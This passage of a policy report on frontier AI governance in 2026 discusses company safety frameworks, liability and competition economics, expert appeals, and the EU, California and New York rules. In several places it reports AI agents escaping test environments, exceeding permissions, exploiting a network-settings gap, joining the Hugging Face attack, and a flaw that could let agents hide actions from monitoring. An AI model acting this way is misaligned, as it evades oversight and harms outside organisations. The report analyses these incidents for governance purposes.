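Again, the clearest written basis was OpenAI's general promise to stop if the risk was unacceptable. The model had used a gap in the network settings, and the company could not have determined how to respond from any capability threshold.

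#### GPT-6.1 Astra

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, fits the written rules best. The *Frontier Governance Framework* bars OpenAI from releasing a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level. If its leaders thought a model that exceeded its permissions was too risky, the rule required them to hold it back. But the framework doesn't define the acceptable level with a number, so they could also have judged the risk low enough and released the model under the same rule.

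The loss-of-control tiers would not have settled the question either. They mostly describe how capable a model is, while the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was what it tended to do. A less capable model with the same tendencies might be in a lower tier and still cause trouble.

#### How matters stood at the end of the year

Under most frameworks, a dangerous test result is supposed to prompt a company to act. In 2026, however, the companies acted mainly because models had escaped their test environments or exceeded their permissions. These are early forms of the loss-of-control problem, for which SaferAI had found the weakest safeguards. The pauses are good evidence that the companies' leaders were willing to accept some delay, but weaker evidence that the frameworks would restrain leaders who were unwilling to.

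Outsiders were also finding problems that OpenAI had missed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

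The safety cases that OpenAI had introduced by November could give its own reviewers a clearer basis for stopping a training run.

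## Why experts want public institutions

The pauses of 2026 happened because company leaders chose them. Many experts want public institutions, such as regulators, testing bodies and international agreements, that could make a company stop even if its leaders disagreed. These experts give five main reasons, which support somewhat different measures.

### Harm falls on outsiders

A company that releases a dangerous model earns the revenue, but most of the harm may fall on people who have no dealings with the company. Economists call this an externality.

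Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model before finishing its safety work. Releasing it early carries a 0.5% chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. Even if a court holds the firm responsible for all the damage, the firm cannot lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth.

| | The firm | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
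| Gain from early release | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Loss in a disaster | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Expected loss (0.5% of that) | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected result | $5 billion gain | $40 billion loss |
| Highest chance of disaster worth accepting | 1% | 0.1% |

The last row is the gain divided by the loss. If the chance of disaster is between 0.1% and 1%, a firm that follows its own financial interest will release a model that society would want it to hold back.

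Liability law, which makes people pay for harm they cause, would work better for a smaller disaster. If the worst case were $500 billion, the firm could pay for all of it, and its expected loss would match society's. For the larger disaster, the government could require the firm to insure against the full $10 trillion. A fair premium would be $50 billion, so the firm would delay the release. But it is hard to imagine an insurer that could pay out that much, and a regulator with the power to forbid the release could prevent it without anyone needing the money.

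Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that companies would quickly stop behaving irresponsibly if they faced fines in the billions or their heads faced prison, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Prison sentences have an advantage over damages because a company's value does not limit them, but prosecutors can use them only after somebody has broken a law.

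The example leaves out benefits to other people. If early release were worth more than $40 billion to the firm's customers and to patients waiting for new drugs, society would gain too. A firm that ignores outsiders can therefore be too cautious as well as too reckless. The argument is strongest for models that could cause far more damage than their developer could pay for.

### Competition punishes caution

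Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In this game theory problem, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The next table gives invented yearly profits for one of two identical companies.

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
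|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | $8 billion | $3 billion |
| The company races | $12 billion | $5 billion |

Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn $5 billion each. If both had slowed down, each would have earned $8 billion. A promise to slow down does not solve the problem because each company would gain by breaking it. A $5 billion fine for racing would solve it. Racing would then earn $7 billion if the other company slowed down and nothing if it raced, which is less than slowing down would earn in either case.

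Fining companies for racing only works if someone can tell which ones are racing. Companies could in principle check on one another and agree to slow down without a government, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Real companies have more choice than the table implies. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in 2026, though only for weeks. Competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices had attracted them. He says other companies then become much more interested in those practices, an effect he calls a "race to the top".

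This is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt and visible to job candidates. It is much less likely to persuade a company to give up a year's lead. Anthropic cited competition as one reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

### Developers hold the information

A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests the model failed and how often the model nearly escaped, while outsiders mostly know what the company tells them. In a July letter, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argued that the Hugging Face incident showed how little insight the US government has into the most advanced models. It also complained that the government had no clear process for evaluating safety concerns, and asked for an investigation with independent auditors.

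The obvious remedy is to make companies report. In a September address to the UN Security Council, Clement Delangue of Hugging Face suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. At the same meeting, Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, Xinhua reported. Without a common definition, the company that reports most honestly may appear to have the most incidents.

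This argument also supports some caution about regulation. If developers know far more than officials do, officials may write rules that miss the real danger or require useless work. Attackers could also learn from full agent traces how to repeat a break-in. Both problems are reasons to have developers report confidentially to a public body with technical staff, at least until the developer has repaired the flaw. They are also reasons to start with reporting, because officials need information before they can write good rules on anything else.

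### The public should decide what risk it bears

People whose hospital depends on software that an AI agent might attack can't refuse that risk the way a patient can refuse an experimental drug. In the liability example, a few executives decide that everyone else will face a 0.5% chance of disaster. Even if they are careful and their estimate is right, nobody authorized them to make that decision.

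Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. But someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be. If a public regulator set that standard, as in aviation, people without technical knowledge could influence, through the governments they elect, how much risk is acceptable.

The argument for public institutions is about who should set limits on AI, and it leaves open how strict those limits should be. Voters may accept more danger in return for better medicine or higher incomes. President Trump, who won an election, has rejected a slowdown. A government that refuses to set limits is also making a public decision, but it represents only its own country, and people elsewhere may face the same risk without having had a vote.

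### Risks cross borders

Bengio told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI. A country may regulate its own developers strictly and still suffer an attack by someone using a model built abroad. Smaller countries have little influence over a company that builds its models elsewhere and earns little from their citizens.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, wants an international institution to oversee AI and compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison only partly works, because nuclear inspectors can count and weigh uranium, but a model's weights are a file that anyone can copy. Large data centres are much harder to hide, so inspectors could monitor computing power. They would still have to test the models to find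 out what the models can do.

Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to check that countries keep their commitments, common standards for testing, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. A weapons ban is a sensible place to begin because it does not require any country to give up an economic advantage, but it would do little about rival countries racing to automate AI research.

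Spielkamp objects that a global treaty would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thinks the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws and holding developers liable. American law could indeed reach most of the leading developers quickly, because they are American. But other countries would then depend on the American government. Until 11 October 2026, for example, the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving Britain's AISI early access to their models for safety tests.

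### A plan published in *Science*

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published in *Science* in May 2024, turned several of these arguments into a plan. Its 25 authors include the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several specialists in law and policy.

The paper argues that society was preparing much too slowly. Each year, investment in training the leading models tripled, chips became 1.4 times as cost-effective, and training methods became 2.5 times as efficient. Together, these imply that the effective computing power behind the best models grew about tenfold a year. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. The paper calls on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

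#### Rules that tighten when abilities appear

A law written for today's models may be too strict if progress stalls and too weak if progress speeds up. The paper therefore proposes rules that take effect automatically when AI gains certain abilities and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve can then support the same law.

Suppose a 2024 law had required outside approval for any model that could complete AISI's simulated attack on a company. Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was the first model AISI reported could do so. The requirement would have applied to it at once, without a new vote in parliament.

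This works only if tests find the abilities in time. The paper acknowledges that they may not and recommends large safety margins. It does not specify which abilities should trigger which rules.

#### Government insight

The experts want regulators to require incident reports, whistleblower protections, and registration of key facts about frontier systems and their training data. Regulators would also monitor model development and supercomputer use. Developers would have to let outside auditors work on site, examine a model's inner workings, and train it further to see what it could do.

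The auditors would have this access from the start of development. The paper criticises earlier government initiatives for leaving out military systems and systems still in research. An unreleased prototype was responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack, which makes the criticism about research systems look well founded.

#### Burden of proof

Under the plan, a developer would have to show in a safety case that its risks were within acceptable limits. The regulator would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. The plan gives two reasons for this: tests easily miss problems, and governments may not be able to build enough expertise quickly. Governments would still set the limits, employ people to examine the safety cases, run their own tests and hold developers liable for safety claims that turned out to be false.

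The paper also makes the political point that anyone who expects AI to remain limited should expect this requirement to impose little burden, because it is easier to show that a system is safe when it cannot do very much.

#### Liability and licensing

Some experts propose making developers liable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including harms that foreseeably follow from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour the developer cannot predict. This would make it harder for a company to excuse itself by saying that nobody knew what the model would do.

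Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, such as ones that could get around human control. They should also be able to halt development, limit what such systems may do without human approval, and require security strong enough to stop hackers working for foreign states. Unlike liability, licensing applies before harm happens, so it can prevent the $10 trillion disaster in the earlier example.

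The experts would leave small, predictable models and low-risk academic research largely alone. Until laws were ready, they wanted companies to publish detailed commitments about what they would do if their models developed dangerous abilities. Regulators would then use the best commitments to set standards for everyone.

The plan relies heavily on comparisons with aviation, medicine and nuclear power, where public oversight has a long record. It includes no estimate of its cost or of how much it would reduce the risk. It is also unclear how quickly a government could hire enough specialists, since most would have to come from the companies it was regulating.

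### What experts told a survey

The 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing* reports a survey of 51 experts. 98% of them agreed somewhat or strongly that laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence should test their models for dangerous abilities, and 93% agreed that the laboratories should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones.

These figures show strong support among respondents, but 51 is a small sample, and experts who worry about AI may be more likely to fill in a survey about its dangers. The second percentage does not match any whole number of people out of 51, so some probably skipped that question. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026.

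The wording matters even more. Both statements are about what laboratories should do, so someone could agree with them while opposing any law. People could also set different thresholds for "sufficiently dangerous". Two experts might agree with the second statement even if one would pause today and the other only if a model could take over the world.

Open letters are even weaker evidence of expert opinion in general, because they show how many people signed but not how many read the letter and declined. They are better evidence of what particular people are willing to support in public.

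### From extinction to red lines

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and Bengio also signed, but LeCun did not. The statement proposed no measures, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out.

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists and politicians called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on binding "red lines" for AI, such as a ban on letting it launch nuclear weapons. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, notes that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, did not join, although an OpenAI co-founder and some employees of other AI companies did. The company heads had been more willing to endorse a warning than a binding rule.

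### The appeals of 2026

Five appeals between July and October show how far opinion had moved and where it still differed.

| Appeal | Who supported it | What it asks for | Who stayed out or objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | US support for international work on tools to control the pace of AI development | Press lists of prominent signatories include only one head of a leading company, Amodei |
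| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Altman and Musk, in brief posts | Evaluators inside companies, then coordination between companies and between countries | President Trump |
| Political leaders' statement, 21 September | 22 leaders from 20 countries at its launch | Mandatory tests, common standards and a possible UN institution | The leaders of the US, China, Britain and France |
| Moratorium call, September | More than 60 civil society organisations and experts | A global moratorium on frontier AI | Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable |
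| Scientists' letter, 13 October | About 400 scientists from 34 countries | An international body for containment standards and incident reports | LeCun |

#### "Pacing the Frontier"

Companies and countries all face pressure not to slow down alone, so the statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* calls for "technical and governance tools" to set the pace of automated AI development. These would provide the ability to slow down, but the statement does not ask anyone to do so yet.

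A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The total passed 1,200 within a day (Fortune, 2026) and later reached 1,324. Signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind and Dawn Song of Meta, who had both helped write the *Science* paper, also signed.

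The signatories' reasons varied. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would rather the companies design the tools voluntarily before the US government steps in. The signatures therefore show wide support for a way to slow down, but much less agreement on who should control it.

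Others made proposals that month. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted the US government to help create a standards body, and that a group of economists had called for stronger regulation.

#### Amodei's essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6–12 months such a group could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

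His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with employee-level access. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

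Altman agreed on pacing and promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during a test.

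In November Amodei outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on both the general pace of progress and AI that fully automates its own improvement. He wants any federal law to set a minimum that American states may exceed, and says compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits.

#### The political leaders

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, warns that frontier AI poses serious risks if it is not managed properly. President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Støre launched it together. According to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries were involved, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, as well as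 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

The leaders want evaluators to have enough access to judge a model's risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted tests, so that poorer countries do not fall further behind. According to the Hindustan Times, they asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify them and call governments together when AI crosses certain thresholds. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea.

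The statement is not binding and does not define the thresholds. Without the US and China, its signatories govern few of the companies that build frontier models, but they govern many of the customers, and a country can block the sale of a model that has not passed a test.

#### The moratorium

The call for a moratorium, which the Business and Human Rights Centre reported in *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, asks for the most drastic measure of the five. An earlier statement, from October 2025, asked more narrowly for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could outperform people at nearly all mental tasks, until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. Superintelligence does not yet exist, whereas frontier AI includes the best models that companies already sell. More than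 50,000 people endorsed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety. They included Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice.

#### The scientists' letter

The October letter focuses on models capable of cyberattacks. The scientists want developers to keep these models off outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and argue that voluntary commitments are not enough. The international body they propose would keep a register of significant incidents and eventually publish it. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* contrasts the signatories with LeCun, who blames the incidents mainly on poor engineering.

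The two sides are closer than this suggests. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter, which calls some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". If careless engineering caused a break-in, a containment standard is a natural response, just as building codes are to careless building. LeCun's explanation counts against claims that today's models threaten human survival, but it does not show that companies will isolate their models properly without a rule.

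### Acting before the evidence is in

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm from AI may come first.

Amodei's example of how acting early can go wrong is the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for in 2023. He thinks it made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could have learned little from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, which makes extra time more valuable.

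One reply is that more expensive measures need stronger evidence. Suppose again that the possible disaster costs $10 trillion. A reporting rule that costs $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.01 percentage points ($1 billion / $10 trillion). A halt that costs $500 billion would have to lower the chance by more than 5 points. Weak evidence may therefore justify the reporting rule but not the halt.

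The *Science* paper's automatic rules are another way to address this dilemma. Legislators can debate a strict rule calmly in advance, and companies face it only if the dangerous ability appears. Reporting also produces some of the missing evidence. But if a danger gives no warning, governments would still have to act on theory or not at all.

### Large firms and the cost to innovation

Regulation can help the companies it is supposed to restrain. Suppose a rule requires each developer to spend $50 million a year on audits and paperwork. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half for one that earns $100 million. The large company might welcome the rule because it keeps the small one out of the market. The large company's former employees may also end up writing the rule, since few other people understand the technology.

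People grew more suspicious of the companies' motives because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that companies calling for slower progress were still raising money to build more capable systems. A year earlier, LeCun had called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about dangerous AI while building it, The Decoder reported in *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

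A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to examine the rule's details. Amodei supports stricter state laws and continued liability, which would expose Anthropic to extra costs. That counts against the view that he only wants protection from competitors. However, he also wants a crackdown on "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model. This would protect Anthropic's business as well as its safeguards.

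The usual way to limit capture is to regulate only the few most powerful systems. This protects most small companies, but not a new company that wants to build a frontier model or publish its weights. In July, Nvidia and other large technology companies urged the US government not to ban open models, arguing in a letter quoted by Willison that building on existing technologies has "helped drive innovation". Requirements that only a closed service can meet, such as monitoring every user, would effectively ban open versions of the most capable models.

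Even fair regulation does harm if it delays AI's benefits. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, more people will die with each year of delay. He would still accept a delay of a year or two, because he thinks safety researchers could use the time to greatly reduce the risk. Someone who doubts that they would make much progress should be less willing to wait.

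Some warnings about the cost of regulation are probably exaggerated. In 2023 Altman threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over the EU's planned rules, then took the threat back.

### Resilience as an alternative

Some researchers, most prominently the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, see AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that AI will change society over decades, leaving time to adapt, because organisations are slow to adopt even very useful inventions. They therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and to be wary of restricting who may build AI.

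In August 2026, more than 100 companies signed an open letter calling for stronger defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories. The version OpenAI published asks every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, limit what each user and program can access, and replace systems it cannot secure.

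The letter's urgency does not fit the "normal technology" view very well. It warned that attacks would become far more widespread "in the coming months", much less time than a hospital usually needs to replace its computers. Attackers can adopt AI quickly even if most organisations are slow to do so.

Resilience also raises the question of who should pay. The letter asks hospitals and small firms to spend more on protection against a danger that some of the signatories are helping to create. Those with little money will probably spend too little unless a government helps them, so resilience also needs public institutions. It works well alongside limits on developers, but is a poor replacement for them where harm spreads faster than people can repair the damage.

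### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The reasoning is the competition argument applied to countries. If the United States slows down and China does not, China could gain a military and economic advantage, and the most capable models might come from developers with weaker safeguards.

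Amodei takes the danger seriously but thinks the United States can slow down without losing its lead. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express lists what he wants in return, including limits on sales of advanced chips to China and better protection against the theft of models. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, which would leave more room for caution.

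The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude China from global governance. The export limits in Amodei's plan make it safer for the United States to slow down, but they also give China a reason to distrust an agreement. A narrow deal on incidents or biological weapons could survive that distrust more easily than a shared limit on the pace of AI development.

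European officials object instead that they already have a suitable law. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. She may be right about the powers the law gives regulators, but the scientists who wrote that month were also worried about models tested outside Europe, which can attack a European company without being on sale there.

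### Is managing the risk enough?

Supporters of a moratorium think the measures above are too weak, because risk management depends on people being able to estimate a risk, reduce it and stop in time. In their view, no audit can make it acceptable to build a superintelligent system if nobody knows how to control it and one mistake could be fatal.

thezvi shares some of this concern. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he supports Amodei's legal proposals but doubts that they have "teeth". The leading companies already test their models before release, so a duty to test changes little unless somebody can reject the results. A company could also write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals very little. He adds that evaluators inside the companies have received less access than the companies had promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

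Amodei replies that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can make AI safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi points out that Amodei does not explain why he expects to notice in time. This is a serious gap, because a company with a lot of money at stake may be slow to conclude that its product cannot be made safe.

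A moratorium would be hard to enforce because it would have to cover every country able to train a frontier model, and inspectors would have to detect secret projects. A partial moratorium might move the work to whoever refused to join. Limits on the pace of development would be hard to enforce for the same reasons, although governments might find them easier to accept.

The two positions can be similar in practice. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed both the *Science* paper and the 2025 statement on superintelligence, says the statement was a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". If no developer could yet make a convincing safety case, both this proposal and a strict licensing system would stop development until the evidence was good enough.

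Much of the remaining disagreement is over whether that evidence will ever appear, and what to do if every country could be persuaded to wait. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If Amodei would, his objection is mainly that an agreement is hard to reach. Otherwise, he is relying on his belief that developers can make AI safe, and that belief needs much stronger evidence than a promise to stop.

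## What laws and public bodies now require

By December 2026 the European Union and California had turned parts of frontier AI risk management into law, and New York was about to follow. China had regulated public AI services since 2023. The United States had no comparable federal law, only a voluntary agreement that six companies had signed at the White House in September.

| Rules | Who has to follow them | Since when | Who enforces them | Highest penalty |
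|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | Developers that offer such models in the EU | August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2026 | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
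| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 1 January 2027 | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China, generative AI measures | Companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public | August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies | Suspension of the service |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | 29 September 2026 | Nobody | None |

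California and the EU both use computing power to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, including any later fine-tuning. The EU presumes that a model needs closer attention at 10^25, a tenth of that amount. A start-up that crossed California's threshold while earning only $50 million a year would have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but would not need a safety framework.

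The AI Act states its duties for these models in general terms, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 supplies the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that it does.

### Publishing a safety framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and risks from models that only the company's staff use, but the developer only has to describe its approach to each. The law would allow one company to require stronger safeguards as soon as a model gives novices significant help with a biological weapon, and another to wait until the model can plan the whole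 attack.

The duty to follow the framework is more demanding, because a company that breaks its own published rules now risks a penalty. But it can still change the rules. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law allows such a change if the developer publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic published both. The unexplained changes that SaferAI found at xAI and Google DeepMind in 2025 would now need a justification if they were important enough to count as "material".

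Companies that sign the EU's Code also write a framework and give the AI Office the full text, including passages they keep from the public. In California, a company may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must explain why and keep the original for five years.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, defends this light approach in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. It argues that disclosure leaves room to experiment and lets lawmakers base later rules on demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that nobody systematically checks whether companies comply. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

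Both arguments have merit and are compatible. As long as nobody knows the best way to limit a risk, there is a good case for letting companies try different methods, but that doesn't justify taking their word for whether they used them.

### Assessing risk before release

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

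The developer can publish the summary on launch day, when it is too late for outsiders to object. SB 53 also does not prohibit releasing a model whose assessment shows a high risk. The developer would have to follow its own framework, so whether it could release the model would depend on what it had promised there.

A missing risk assessment is easy to notice. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged in September that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments for its latest models, including assessments of loss of control. If the group is right, the Attorney General could prove a violation without judging how dangerous the models are. Showing that a company had published a poor assessment would be much harder.

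SB 53 also covers some risks that arise before a model is released. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. This is the part of the law most relevant to the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. But the summaries are confidential, and SB 53 doesn't give the office the power to order changes.

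Under the EU's Code, a developer gives the AI Office a report on each model by the time it puts the model on the market. It also promises to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. As in the company frameworks, the developer largely defines "acceptable", but here officials can question the definition.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which could protect a company whose unreleased model attacks someone during a test. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the Commission's plans who think the Commission could still treat the summer's break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and which OpenAI offers as a product, than for a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

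China does more before release, but mainly to control content. Companies whose public AI services could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. National standards describe how to test a service's training data and answers, and they focus heavily on illegal or politically forbidden content. A separate national framework discusses loss of control and misuse for weapons, but it is only guidance. China can therefore keep a model off the market, but officials would learn little from the required tests about whether agents might escape from a sandbox.

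### Letting in testers and auditors

The EU requires outside testers to examine what the most capable models can do. This differs from an audit, which checks whether a company followed its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described the testing requirement in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) and said the Commission had asked the largest companies how they were meeting it. The Code allows exceptions, for instance when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

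SB 53 only requires a company to describe its approach to outside assessment and disclose how much outside assessment it used. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The final law left out the audit requirement. Illinois has since gone further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028.

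On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to have an audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

California's AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or use anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the company in the previous 12 months. SB 813 adds a higher, optional status for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Governor Newsom then ordered officials to open the registry in 2027, but Mondaq's *California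 Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives two deadlines, 1 May and 1 December.

SB 813 gives companies one new reason to pay for an audit. If somebody sues over harm from a model, it makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This might save a careful developer a great deal of money, but it might do the same for a careless developer that found an undemanding auditor, so the rules on auditors' independence matter.

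The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the group feared that California would create its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. OpenAI supported the laws. Audits will cost more if auditors have to follow several sets of rules instead of one, but SB 813 reduces this problem by letting companies reuse audits done under similar standards.

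Money can also weaken an auditor's independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies to keep their business, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In November, a report based on advice from four experts Newsom had convened recommended compulsory testing by licensed auditors and suggested that state officials could assign auditors to companies. Assigning auditors would address this pressure more directly than a registry, since an auditor who displeased a company would not lose the next contract.

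### The public testing institutes

Britain's AISI has published some of the best evidence on what frontier models can do, but it has no legal right to test them. It gets early access through voluntary agreements with developers. The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on voluntary agreements.

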